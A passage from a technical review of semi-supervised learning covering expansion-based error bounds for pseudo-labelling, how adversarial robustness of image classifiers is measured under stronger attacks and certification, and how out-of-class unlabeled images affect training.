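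- **Expansion:** within each class, the neighbours of any small set of inputs, including the set itself, have at least c times the probability of that set, with c > 3. A "small" set is one no larger than the worst share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class.
- **Separation:** the true class changes within distance r for only a small share s of inputs.
- **Decent pseudo-labels:** fewer than a third are wrong in every class.

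The learner minimises a weighted sum of its disagreement with the pseudo-labels and its inconsistency, which is the smoothness loss again, here at radius r. The resulting classifier satisfies

$$
\text{error}\;\le\;\frac{2}{c-1}\,(\text{pseudo-label error})+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,s ,
$$

where c may not exceed one divided by the worst share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class. With 10% of pseudo-labels wrong in every class, c = 6 and s = 0.5%, the bound is 5.2%, about half the original error. At c = 3 it is no better than the pseudo-labels.

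The proof is easiest to follow for a perfectly consistent classifier. Suppose it repeats the pseudo-labels' mistakes on some set of inputs. Because it is consistent, it must also give the same wrong answer on all their neighbours. By expansion, the neighbours are more numerous, and most of them have correct pseudo-labels, which the classifier now contradicts. Repeating the mistakes therefore reduces its overall agreement with the pseudo-labels, unless the set is very small.

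For example, suppose ten cat pictures form a chain, each a neighbour of the next, and ten dog pictures form a separate chain. The pseudo-labels are correct except that two adjacent cats are labelled as dogs. A perfectly consistent classifier must give every picture in a chain the same label, which will be the one that contradicts the fewest pseudo-labels. The table shows this case and four variations of it.

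| Case | Result | Errors in pseudo-labels | Errors after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As described | "Cat" contradicts 2 pseudo-labels in the cat chain and "dog" contradicts 8 | 2 | 0 |
| The two mislabelled cats have no neighbours among the other cats | The pair stays "dog" | 2 | 2 |
| They form a separate group with one correctly labelled cat | All three become "dog" | 2 | 3 |
| Six cats have the wrong pseudo-label | The whole cat chain becomes "dog" | 6 | 10 |
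| One cat and one dog are neighbours | All twenty become "dog" | 2 | 10 |

The last case is so bad because the example allows no inconsistency. If inconsistency were only penalised, the classifier could change its answer between the neighbouring cat and dog. This would make two inputs inconsistent, which adds less to the loss than contradicting eight pseudo-labels. But a penalised classifier can also change its answer across a thin link inside a class and keep a group of mistakes, so the theorem requires strong expansion and not just an unbroken chain. Someone who adds inputs to the unlabeled set can deliberately create false links, as a later section describes.

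A larger radius r gives every set more neighbours, which strengthens expansion, but it also weakens separation because inputs from different classes can become neighbours. This fits Miyato and colleagues' finding that accuracy peaked at an intermediate radius. Image augmentation adds neighbours that still show the same object, so it can strengthen expansion with less risk to separation.

### From the whole distribution to a training set

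Real training images don't form chains like these. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with Gaussian classes, scaled so that points are at a distance of about 1 from the centre. In 3,072 dimensions, their example sets r to 0.009, so neighbours are at most 0.018 apart. Two random points of the same class are about 1.4 apart, so no training point has another as its neighbour.

The full distribution nevertheless expands. Among all sets of a given probability, the part of the cloud on one side of a flat cut grows least. A cut through the centre leaves 50% of the cloud on each side. Moving the cut by 0.018, which is one standard deviation here, raises one side's share to 84%, a factor of 1.7. At three times the radius, a slice with 16% of the cloud grows about sixfold, which is enough for the theorem about pseudo-labels.

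Labels therefore spread through inputs that the learner never sees, which works only if a network that is consistent around its training images is also consistent elsewhere. Wei and colleagues prove that this consistency carries over if the network keeps a large enough margin. The number of unlabeled inputs their proof requires grows polynomially in the dimension, whereas earlier theories of clusters required exponentially many.

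Their evidence that real images expand is indirect. They treated an image generator's output as the full distribution and searched it for correctly classified images near misclassified ones. They found close matches, while the nearest images in a sample of 100,000 were much further away. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible classifier for the objective, which gradient descent may not do.

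A second theorem does not need pseudo-labels. If sets containing up to half of a class also expand, for any c > 1, then minimising inconsistency alone recovers the classes, with an error of at most the larger of 2s and cs/(c − 1). A few labels are then enough to name them. The learner must assign a reasonable share of the inputs to every class, because otherwise it could give every input the same label. Penalties that reward only agreement have this weakness in other settings too. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that a language model trained to agree with its own majority answers on mathematics problems tended to collapse. Using majority answers from a fixed earlier version of the model kept training stable and performed about as well.

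*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) applies expansion to a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels. The strong model keeps only some of these labels, as FixMatch keeps only confident ones. A bound on its error for the discarded inputs assumes that they expand into the kept inputs and that the two groups have similar distributions. Raising the confidence threshold makes the kept labels more accurate but the groups less alike, so past some point the guarantee no longer applies.

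The bounds can be loose even when they hold. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) estimated the expansion factor for a network that outlines cell nuclei in brain images. The bound on the network's error was 0.32, but the measured error was 0.17. The measured error was also lower than the error of the automatic labels the network learned from.

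## How well the measured robustness holds up

Almost every robust accuracy quoted so far was measured with one particular attack, and a stronger attack can only lower it. Some of the gains from unlabeled data remain under stronger attacks, but one of the best-known nearly disappears.

### Why the figure depends on the attack

An attack that finds no harmful perturbation may have missed one. A common reason is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients give the attacker no useful direction although harmful perturbations exist nearby. Scaling up a model's weights can be enough to cause it. In the two-class logistic model from earlier sections, the weight vector has length 5, so an input with a logit of 1 is 0.2 away from the decision boundary. Multiplying the weights and the constant by 100 leaves the boundary where it was but raises the logit to 100. The probability of the predicted class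 then differs from 1 by about 4·10⁻⁴⁴, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The computed gradient of −log p is therefore zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point, although a perturbation slightly longer than 0.2 can still change the prediction.

An attack can avoid this problem by working with the logits. Uesato and colleagues search for the change that most lowers the margin

$$
J(x')=z_y(x')-\max_{i\ne y}z_i(x'),
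$$

where z_i is the logit of class i and y is the true label. The margin is negative exactly when the model misclassifies x′. Multiplying the weights by 100 makes its slope steeper, not zero.

Two features of the methods in this report could plausibly cause masking. Entropy minimisation rewards large logits, as in the example. A one-round search during training uses only the curvature at the input, so a model could lower its penalty by becoming flat there while its predictions still change a short distance away. A test that reuses the training search would miss those changes.

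### The original test of virtual adversarial training

The 2017 test found its adversarial examples with the same search used in training. Miyato and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network with the penalty and one without it, made virtual adversarial examples from each, and had both networks classify both sets at a range of perturbation sizes. At a perturbation length of about 1, where the images are visibly damaged but mostly still recognisable, the network trained with the penalty made far fewer errors on both sets.

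The measured robustness shows that training had the effect the penalty was designed to produce, and that this effect carries over to perturbations computed from another network. It is weak evidence of robustness to a determined attacker, because the search for perturbations maximises the change in the prediction without using the true label, and the direction it finds from a random start may well point away from the decision boundary.

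Another observation by Miyato and colleagues suggests that the search was a weak attack. Under very large perturbations, the network trained without the penalty often kept its original answer, while the network trained with it changed its answer. They consider the change more natural, since the images no longer look like anything. But a larger radius gives an attacker more options, so an undefended network should be easy to fool. Since it often kept its answer, the search was probably choosing poor directions.

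### Ladder networks and the choice of norm

Shinoda and colleagues tested their MNIST models with a proper attack, though it took only one step. In their main result, which used five labels per class, error under attack was 9.9% for virtual adversarial training, 68.6% for the plain ladder network and 2.4% for the ladder network with adversarial noise in every layer. The abstract describes the attack as L2, but the detailed results list these values under the L1 norm (the sum of absolute changes).

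The table gives errors in per cent, and "combination" means the ladder network with adversarial noise in every layer.

| Test images | Labels | Virtual adversarial training | Ladder network | Combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 50 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| L1 attack | 50 | 9.9 | 68.6 | 2.4 |
| L2 attack | 50 | 10 | 26 | 1.6 |
| L∞ attack | 50 | 22 | 54 | 56 |
| Unaltered | 100 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
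| L1 attack | 100 | 4 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| L2 attack | 100 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| L∞ attack | 100 | 16 | 58 | 60 |

Under the L∞ attack the ranking reverses, and virtual adversarial training does best by a wide margin. Shinoda and colleagues computed their training perturbations with an L∞ limit, which may explain why the penalty helped most against that attack. But that choice doesn't explain why the combination, which also used L∞-limited perturbations, did no better than the plain ladder network.

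The 68.6% figure is doubtful. With 100 labels instead of 50, the ladder network's error under the same kind of attack was 2.3%, although its error on unaltered images was almost the same. Fifty extra labels are unlikely to make a very fragile network nearly immune. The L1 and L2 attacks also had almost no effect on most of the models trained with 100 labels, so they were probably too weak to show which models were more robust. The results do show that the combination isn't generally robust, because a single L∞ step made it misclassify more than half of the test images.

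### One network under three attacks

The strongest network from Uesato and colleagues shows how much measured robustness can depend on the attack. They trained it with their combined loss, using all CIFAR-10 labels and 200,000 unlabeled images, and attacked it at the usual L∞ radius of 8/255.

| Attack | Search | Gradient steps per image, at most | Robust accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20-step gradient attack | One run | 20 | 63.65 |
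| Untargeted PGD | 200 steps from each of 20 random starts | 4,000 | 61.10 |
| MultiTargeted | The same, repeated for every wrong class | 36,000 | 56.30 |

The last attack, MultiTargeted, replaces the margin with z_y − z_t for one wrong class t and repeats the full search for each wrong class. An untargeted search always targets whichever wrong class currently has the highest score. On an image of a cat, it can get stuck on "dog", which starts out closest to "cat" but never overtakes it, even though "frog" starts further behind and would have overtaken it. Uesato and colleagues plotted the loss around four images on which only MultiTargeted had succeeded. From most of the allowed region, the slope led PGD away from the perturbation that worked.

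Repeating the same search is less useful. Untargeted PGD did slightly worse with 1,000 random starts of 100 steps each than with 20 starts of 200 steps each.

The stronger attack also changes the comparison with TRADES.

| Training | Network depth | Clean accuracy (%) | 20-step attack (%) | MultiTargeted (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES, labelled images only | 34 | 84.9 | 57.1 | 52.6 |
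| Combined loss, 200,000 unlabeled images | 34 | 85.9 | 62.2 | 53.4 |
| Combined loss, 200,000 unlabeled images | 106 | 86.5 | 63.7 | 56.3 |

At equal depth, the lead over TRADES shrinks from 5.1 points to 0.8. In the earlier comparison of these two networks, under the 20-step attack, the unlabeled images appeared to greatly reduce the boundary error (correct answers that the attack overturns). That reduction disappears under the MultiTargeted attack, where the boundary error is 32.5 points with unlabeled images and 32.3 without. The deepest network keeps a lead of 3.7 points, but there is no TRADES network of that depth, so the extra layers may account for much of the lead.

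Other errors can also be as large as a 0.8-point lead. In an early version of their work, Uesato and colleagues removed only exact copies of test images from the unlabeled set, and the remaining near-copies raised robust accuracy by roughly 0.5 to 2 points across all experiments. They removed the near-copies before producing the figures above.

In their experiments with 4,000 labels, unlabeled images raised robust accuracy from 32.5% to 54.1%, but they tested this only with the 20-step attack. A stronger attack is unlikely to eliminate a gain of more than 20 percentage points, though the gain's true size is uncertain.

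### Checking without gradients

Uesato and colleagues also ran SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients from the network. It changes all pixel values at random by small amounts, measures how the loss changes, and uses many such trials to estimate which direction increases the loss. If masked gradients were making PGD fail, SPSA should find errors that PGD misses.

The network kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA, run for 40 steps with 8,192 samples each, compared with 61.1% under untargeted PGD, and SPSA rarely beat PGD on any single image. This is good evidence against widespread gradient masking, but a model can pass this check and still have an inflated robust accuracy. The MultiTargeted attack showed that the PGD figure was 4.8 points too high.

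When PGD was run from different random starts on randomly selected images, every start ended at nearly the same loss, which suggests that the search had found close to the worst perturbation. On some of the images that only the MultiTargeted attack broke, the final loss varied from start to start. Uesato and colleagues interpret this as gradient masking on those images.

### How far the other robust figures might fall

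Carmon and colleagues measured 62.5% robust accuracy with tuned PGD. More random starts would hardly have changed this result, since going from 2 to 20 lowered accuracy only from 62.7% to 62.3%. But they note that the MultiTargeted attack lowered the published robust accuracy of leading models by 3 to 8 points. A similar drop would put their network between 54% and 60%. The TRADES baseline would fall too, so it is more certain that their network improves on the baseline than by how much.

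A weak attack can also hide a difference in robustness between two networks. Carmon and colleagues found a gap of 7.1 points between their network and TRADES under tuned PGD. When they ran a second attack, by Carlini and Wagner, on 1,000 test images, the two networks tied at about 65% accuracy.

The perturbation radius for SVHN was chosen partly according to whether the attack had converged. At 8/255, accuracy was still falling after 1,000 attack steps, so any figure would have depended on when the attack was stopped. At 4/255, accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, and the reported results use that radius.

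### Ordinary self-training has no robustness to measure

These doubts don't apply to ordinary self-training, which fails under even a simple attack. Carmon and colleagues trained one network this way, without attacking any training images. It classified 96.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, 0.4 percentage points more than the network that supplied its pseudo-labels. A 20-step attack reduced its accuracy to 0.3%, and their tuned attack reduced it to 0%.

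Unlabeled data alone do not make a model robust, because a pseudo-label on an unaltered image constrains the prediction only at that point. Half a million such points cover very little of a 3,072-dimensional space, and an attacker needs only one direction in which the prediction changes quickly. Random augmentation doesn't seem to add robustness either. Uesato and colleagues combined their method with UDA's strong augmentation and saw no significant improvement in robust accuracy.

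### Certification by randomised smoothing

A certificate replaces the search for a harmful perturbation with a proof that none exists within some radius. Randomised smoothing gets one by changing the classifier. Given a network f, the smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that f chooses most often:

$$
g(x)=\arg\max_y\;\Pr\big[f(x+e)=y\big],\qquad e\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).
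$$

Carmon and colleagues rely on a 2019 theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. If f gives class y on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

$$
R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)
$$

can change the answer of g. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p.

The formula comes from the case of a flat decision boundary, where it gives the exact distance. If an input is 0.2 from the boundary and the noise has σ = 0.25, the noise carries the input across only if its component toward the boundary exceeds 0.2, or 0.8 standard deviations, so p = Φ(0.8) = 0.79. The formula then gives 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.2. For a given p, a flat boundary is the worst case, so with any other shape the input must move at least as far to change g's prediction.

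The certificate holds however irregular f is and whatever attack anyone invents later, but it covers only g. A network trained just to be stable under noise can still be very fragile when used on its own, like the one mentioned earlier whose robust accuracy was 0.15%.

### Training a network for the noise

The certified radius is large only if f keeps its answer under noise much larger than the perturbations it has to resist. With σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of about 13.9. Carmon and colleagues prepare the network with the penalty

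$$
\Omega(\theta;x)=\mathbb E_{e\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x+e)\big).
$$

This penalty uses random noise instead of searching for an adversarial perturbation. Compared with simply training on noisy images with their true labels, it lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points but raised certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 by 13 points, on a 110-layer network trained only on labelled data.

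They then used the penalty in robust self-training. An L2 ball of radius 0.435 contains every change to a CIFAR-10 image of up to 2/255 in the L∞ norm, so a certificate for the ball also covers those changes. At that radius, adding 500,000 unlabeled images raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8% and clean accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%. Certified accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points across radii. The gap between clean and certified accuracy narrowed from 19.3 to 16.9 points, so the improvement didn't come only from better classification of unaltered images.

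On SVHN, they could again compare pseudo-labels with true labels. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent at several L2 radii.

| Training images | Radius 0 | Radius 0.22 | Radius 0.435 | Radius 0.555 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 73,000 labelled | 90.1 | 80.2 | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Plus 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 93.2 | 84.5 | 69.7 | 59.5 |
| Plus the same 531,000 with true labels | 93.6 | 84.9 | 70.0 | 59.8 |

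The unlabeled images gave over 90% of the benefit of labeled ones at every radius except zero, where they gave 89%. No stronger attack can undo these gains, so they are the best evidence that unlabeled inputs improve robustness.

The certified radius of 2/255 is a quarter of the 8/255 used in the attack experiments, and the noise level makes certifying 8/255 impossible. Carmon and colleagues estimated p from 10,000 noisy copies per image, allowing a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same class, the lower bound on p is only 0.9993, which caps R at about 0.80. Covering 8/255 in the L∞ norm would take an L2 radius of 1.74. Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set also took 19 hours on two graphics processors, while running their tuned attack took half an hour on four.

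### Standard attacks and more recent tests

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings, so researchers no longer have to tune an attack for every model. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, one with the usual loss and one with a loss based on differences between logits. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

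Combining different attacks helps even when they are equally strong. If two attacks each break 40 of 100 images, and 30 of those images are the same, together they break 50. Where one attack fails badly against a particular model, another usually works. For each model, RobustBench lists the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. RobustBench already covered more than 120 defences when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) appeared. That paper searches automatically for better combinations of attacks.

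Semi-supervised training does less well against AutoAttack when labels are scarce. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization* (2023) reports that both robust self-training and the combined method of Uesato and colleagues do poorly with too few labels, partly because the classifier that supplies the pseudo-labels is inaccurate. Carmon and colleagues got better results with few labels, but they used half a million extra images and tested with their own PGD attack.

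A brief search found no test of the original virtual adversarial training under AutoAttack or a comparable attack. The closest evidence comes from the two L∞ adaptations described earlier, but their results don't transfer well to the original method, which often uses a radius large enough to visibly damage the images.

*Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (Landgraf, Hillemann and Ulrich, 2025) tested UniMatchV2, a semi-supervised descendant of FixMatch that assigns a class to every pixel of an image, on street scenes with simulated fog and rain. Its accuracy was robust, but its confidence was a poor indicator of whether it was right. Even in clear weather, UniMatchV2 was less likely than a network trained only on the labeled images to be uncertain where it was wrong, although it segmented the scenes more accurately. In one unlabeled part of a test image, it confidently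 predicted several people, while the supervised network's prediction was noisy and highly uncertain.

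## Unlabeled inputs that do not belong to the task

A consistency penalty applies to every unlabeled input, even one that belongs to none of the classes. Suppose the two-class logistic model from earlier sections separates cats from dogs, and the unlabeled set contains a picture of a truck with a logit of 0.5, which gives "dog" a probability of 0.62. Neither class is right, so an even split is probably the least bad prediction. The virtual adversarial loss allows an even split because it penalises only changes in the prediction near the truck. But entropy minimisation pushes the logit further from zero, here with a gradient of magnitude 0.12, so the model becomes confident that the truck is a dog.

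Unlabeled pictures of trucks can harm a model that classifies cats and dogs by moving the boundary between the two classes. Wrong answers about the trucks themselves do no harm if the finished model only ever sees cats and dogs. Suppose the pictures lie on a line, with cats between 0 and 3 and dogs between 7 and 10. A boundary at 5 leaves a margin of two units on each side. If unlabeled foxes are added between 4 and 6, the penalties push the boundary out of that range, to about 3.5 or 6.5. The boundary is then only half a unit from one of the classes, so an unusual cat or dog can easily fall on the wrong side. Out-of-class inputs far from every boundary matter much less, because the model's predictions there are already stable and confident.

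### The class-mismatch experiment

Oliver and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in 2018. The task was to tell apart the six animal classes (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse), with 400 labels for each. The unlabeled images always came from four classes, and the experiment varied how many of those were animals. At 25% mismatch, one of the four was a vehicle class. At 100%, all four were vehicle classes (aeroplane, car, ship and truck).

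The mismatch hurt every method they studied, including virtual adversarial training. When it was large enough, adding unlabeled data could make a model less accurate than training on the labelled images alone. They conclude that paying for more labels may be better than collecting unlabeled data that has little to do with the task. *RealMix* (2019) used the same design to test Mean Teacher and MixMatch (which trains on blends of images). Both beat the labelled-only baseline when the mismatch was limited but did far worse than the baseline at 75% and 100%, so they probably stopped helping at some level below 75%.

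Part of the harm may come from the radius and penalty weights, which Oliver and colleagues tuned on ordinary CIFAR-10 and then reused. They note that tuning again might narrow the gap.

### Holding the relevant images fixed

He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, object that such experiments change two things at once. If the size of the unlabeled set is fixed, each added vehicle image replaces an animal image. At 50% mismatch, only two of the six animal classes have any unlabeled images, and at 100% none do. Accuracy may therefore fall because useful images are removed, and the vehicle images may be harmless.

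This objection applies to the slope of the curve, but not to the comparison with the labelled-only baseline at 100% mismatch, where neither model has any unlabeled animals. If the model trained on unlabeled vehicles does worse than the baseline there, the cause must be the vehicles or the penalty's settings.

He and colleagues kept the relevant unlabeled images fixed and added out-of-class images. On CIFAR-10, the first five classes formed the task, with 100 labels in total, and the other five supplied the out-of-class images. They ran a similar test on CIFAR-100 with 1,000 labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, with none and with all of the available out-of-class images.

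| Method | CIFAR-10, none | CIFAR-10, all | CIFAR-100, none | CIFAR-100, all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled images only | 61.7 | 61.7 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| Pseudo-labels | 67.7 | 65.4 | 42.1 | 41.3 |
| Π-model | 66.7 | 63.0 | 42.4 | 42.0 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 71.0 | 63.9 | 44.6 | 40.3 |
| FixMatch | 61.2 | 36.5 | 44.1 | 17.6 |
| SoftMatch | 76.4 | 60.7 | 45.5 | 40.8 |
| OpenMatch | 71.3 | 47.3 | 36.7 | 29.2 |

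Most methods lost accuracy with out-of-class images, so the better-controlled experiment mainly confirms the earlier warning. The abstract emphasises that such images do not necessarily do harm and may even help, which is true of a few cases. For example, UDA's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 38.0% to 39.6%, but stayed below the baseline.

On CIFAR-10, virtual adversarial training lost about three quarters of its advantage, so removing the out-of-class images would have been worthwhile. Using the contaminated set was still slightly better than using no unlabeled images. On CIFAR-100, virtual adversarial training was clearly below the baseline once the set included 80% of the out-of-class images.

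Some methods look robust only because they hardly use the unlabeled data. UASD, which was designed for this problem, stayed at about 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 no matter how many images He and colleagues added, but a model trained only on the labeled data reached 61.7%.

The new design may not remove all dilution either. If each training step draws a random batch from the unlabeled set and the number of steps is fixed, adding out-of-class images makes the model train on each relevant image less often.

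The kind of out-of-class image mattered a good deal. He and colleagues added a fifth of the available amount, all from a single class. Virtual adversarial training reached 65.4% accuracy with dogs and 65.7% with horses, but only 60.6% with trucks, which resemble the cars in the task. Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was even lower with handwritten digits from MNIST, at 56% to 58%. Accuracy was 67.7% when the same amount of out-of-class data was spread over all five CIFAR-10 classes. Digits improved FixMatch's accuracy, from 61.2% to about 70%.

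### Irrelevant images in robust training

The training methods that aim to resist attacks use far larger unlabeled sets, and half a million web images are too many to check by hand. Uesato and colleagues and Carmon and colleagues both took their unlabeled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection built from web searches for 75,062 words without human filtering. Its creators withdrew the dataset in 2020 because it contained offensive images and derogatory labels, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. CIFAR-10, a hand-labelled subset, remains in common use.

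Uesato and colleagues kept only images from searches that matched the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They then ranked the images in each class by the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and took the top 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000. The table gives results for the 34-layer network under the MultiTargeted attack.

| Unlabeled images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
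| 100,000 | 86.04 | 52.64 | 33.40 |
| 200,000 | 85.85 | 53.35 | 32.50 |
| 500,000 | 78.34 | 48.99 | 29.35 |

They attribute the drop at 500,000 images to a larger share of out-of-class images. Clean accuracy fell by 7.5 points and robust accuracy by 4.4, so the boundary error, which is the gap between the two, shrank. This is consistent with their explanation, since out-of-class images would carry bad pseudo-labels but could still teach the model to be stable.

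It wasn't a controlled test, however. The ranking puts the least certain images last, so the additional 300,000 would have worse pseudo-labels even if they all showed CIFAR-10 classes. The networks also struggled to fit the larger sets.

Carmon and colleagues also used 500,000 images and had no such collapse. One difference is that their selection classifier had a "none of these" class. Without that option, a ten-class classifier may assign high confidence to an image outside those ten classes. The two groups used different losses too, so selection may not be the only reason for the different results.

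Imperfect unlabeled images can still improve robustness a lot when labels are scarce. With 4,000 labels and 32,000 unlabeled images, Uesato and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 54.1% under their 20-step attack when the unlabeled images came from CIFAR-10, and 48.6% when they came from the 200,000 selected web images. The web images gave about three quarters of the gain that the CIFAR-10 images gave over training on the labels alone. Some of the shortfall probably comes from differences other than class, since the people who labelled CIFAR-10 had also rejected line drawings and pictures with more than one object.

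Carmon and colleagues mixed random Tiny Images into their selected set to vary how much of the data was relevant. Robust self-training still gave noticeable gains when only half the data was relevant. The version that trains with random noise for certification was more sensitive to irrelevant images than the version that trains on attacks.

They also proved how irrelevant data affects self-training in the two-Gaussian model. Let a share α of the m unlabeled inputs be relevant, and let the rest be pure noise centred halfway between the classes. With γ defined as before, but over the relevant inputs only, the final weights become

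$$
\frac1m\sum_j\hat y_j u_j \;=\; \alpha\gamma\,\mu+\frac1m\sum_j\hat y_j e_j .
$$

Irrelevant inputs add no signal, so the average signal is multiplied by α, but they add as much noise as relevant ones. The learner can still restore the original signal-to-noise ratio with more data. Because averaged noise falls only as 1/√m, this takes 1/α² times as many inputs in total, and 1/α times as many relevant ones. In the earlier example where 18,000n₀ unlabeled inputs were enough, the learner needs 72,000n₀ if half are relevant and 1,800,000n₀ if a tenth are.

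This is a mild case, because noise centred between the classes cancels out, whereas real out-of-class images form clusters of their own. If the irrelevant inputs were centred on another point ν and the first classifier gave nearly all of them the same pseudo-label, they would add about (1 − α)ν or its negative to the weights. More data of the same kind would not remove that error.

### Changing the objective

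The simplest remedy multiplies each input's penalty by a weight between 0 and 1,

$$
\frac1m\sum_{j} w(u_j)\,\Omega(\theta;u_j),
$$

and tries to make the weight small for out-of-class inputs. FixMatch's confidence threshold is a weight of this kind that can only be 0 or 1, and RealMix masks inputs that look out-of-class. SoftMatch, one of the methods in the table by He and colleagues, uses a gradual weight. If c is the probability of the most likely class, and c̄ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of c over the unlabeled inputs, then

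$$
w(u)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(c-\bar c)^2}{2s^2}\Big)\ \text{ if } c<\bar c,\qquad w(u)=1\ \text{ otherwise}.
$$

With c̄ = 0.9 and s = 0.1, a confidence of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.61 and a confidence of 0.6 gives 0.01. On CIFAR-100, SoftMatch lost 4.7 points when all the out-of-class images were present, and FixMatch lost 26.5. But weighting by confidence would also suppress the relevant inputs near the boundary, where virtual adversarial training has most of its effect.

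Open-set consistency gives the model a correct answer for strangers. OpenMatch, from 2021, adds one yes-or-no classifier for each class k, whose output q_k(u) is the probability that u belongs to that class and not to anything else. For two random alterations T₁ and T₂ of the same image, it penalises

$$
\Omega_{\text{open}}(\theta;u)=2\sum_{k}\big(q_k(T_1(u))-q_k(T_2(u))\big)^2 .
$$

All the classifiers can reject a truck, so consistency no longer requires classifying it as a cat or a dog. OpenMatch then applies FixMatch's penalty only to images that the classifier for their predicted class accepts. In the test by He and colleagues, OpenMatch still lost 24.0 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, nearly as much as FixMatch, which lost 24.7 points from a lower starting accuracy.

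A third approach learns the weights. DS3L, from 2020, solves one optimisation problem inside another, which is called bilevel optimisation. With v for the parameters of the weighting function,

$$
\min_v\ \frac1n\sum_i \ell(\theta^*(v);x_i,y_i)\quad\text{where}\quad
\theta^*(v)=\arg\min_\theta\Big[\frac1n\sum_i\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_j w_v(u_j)\,\Omega(\theta;u_j)\Big].
$$

The inner problem trains the classifier with given weights, and the outer problem picks the weights that make the trained classifier best on the labelled examples. *AuxMix* (2022) credits DS3L with a theoretical guarantee of never doing worse than training on labelled data alone. For the labelled loss, this holds because setting every weight to zero gives the labelled-only classifier, so the best weights cannot do worse.

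When labels are few, the labeled loss is a poor guide to how the unlabeled inputs should be weighted. A large network can fit a hundred labeled images perfectly under almost any such weights, so the outer problem has no basis for choosing among them. Any such guarantee about accuracy on new images has to account for this.

A learner can approximate the inner problem with a single gradient step. Raising an input's weight then lowers the labeled loss if the gradient of the input's penalty points in a similar direction to that of the labeled loss. Fix-A-Step uses the same comparison more crudely, dropping the unlabeled loss when the two gradients conflict. In experiments by He and colleagues, Fix-A-Step's accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 66.2% to 50.9% as they added out-of-class images.

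### Filtering by uncertainty before training

A filter can also remove suspect inputs before semi-supervised training begins, and this approach works with any penalty. In *USE* (2026), Chen and colleagues train a first classifier on the labeled images and compute the entropy of its prediction on every unlabeled image. With k classes, entropy runs from 0 to log k. They found that images from the task's classes cluster at low entropy, similar images from other classes spread fairly evenly over the range, and unrelated images cluster at the high end.

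The filter compares the density of these entropies, p̂(h), with the flat density 1/log k. It sets the threshold at the first point where p̂ falls to the flat level,

$$
h^*=\min\big\{h:\ \hat p(h)=1/\log k,\ \hat p'(h)\le 0\big\},
$$

and discards everything above it. The shape of the distribution describes the unlabeled set before any accuracy figure exists, and computing it requires no labels beyond those used to train the first classifier.

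In their main test, Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-100 with 200 labels and a pretrained network. They kept 50,000 relevant unlabeled images and added unrelated photographs from Tiny ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy of virtual adversarial training in per cent. Training on the labeled images alone gave 64.7%.

| Share of unlabeled set from Tiny ImageNet | Without filter | With filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
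| 0% | 69.8 | 73.2 |
| 20% | 62.3 | 72.0 |
| 40% | 61.8 | 71.4 |
| 60% | 59.9 | 71.3 |
| 80% | 55.8 | 70.4 |

Without the filter, using the unlabeled set was worse than leaving it out even when only a fifth of its images were out-of-class. The filter kept the method above 70% throughout. However, it also added 3.4 points when there were no irrelevant images to remove, so part of its benefit comes from discarding relevant images that were difficult for the first classifier.

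Adding house numbers from SVHN did not reduce the accuracy of virtual adversarial training in this experiment. Accuracy was 70.0% without them and 70.6% when they made up 80% of the set. This conflicts with He and colleagues, who found handwritten digits especially damaging. One possible explanation is that Chen and colleagues started from a pretrained network, which may already place digits far from the boundaries between object classes, but neither experiment tests this.

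FixMatch gained nothing from the filter on SVHN, and its average accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.9%. FixMatch's own threshold already excludes most uncertain images. The filter also can't remove images that the model misclassifies with confidence. If similar out-of-class images are spread evenly over the entropy range, an entropy threshold of 1.5 lets about a third of them through when there are 100 classes.

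Jia, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task*, try to predict before training whether a penalty will help at all. They bound the error by

$$
1-(1-a)(1-b)(1-c),
$$

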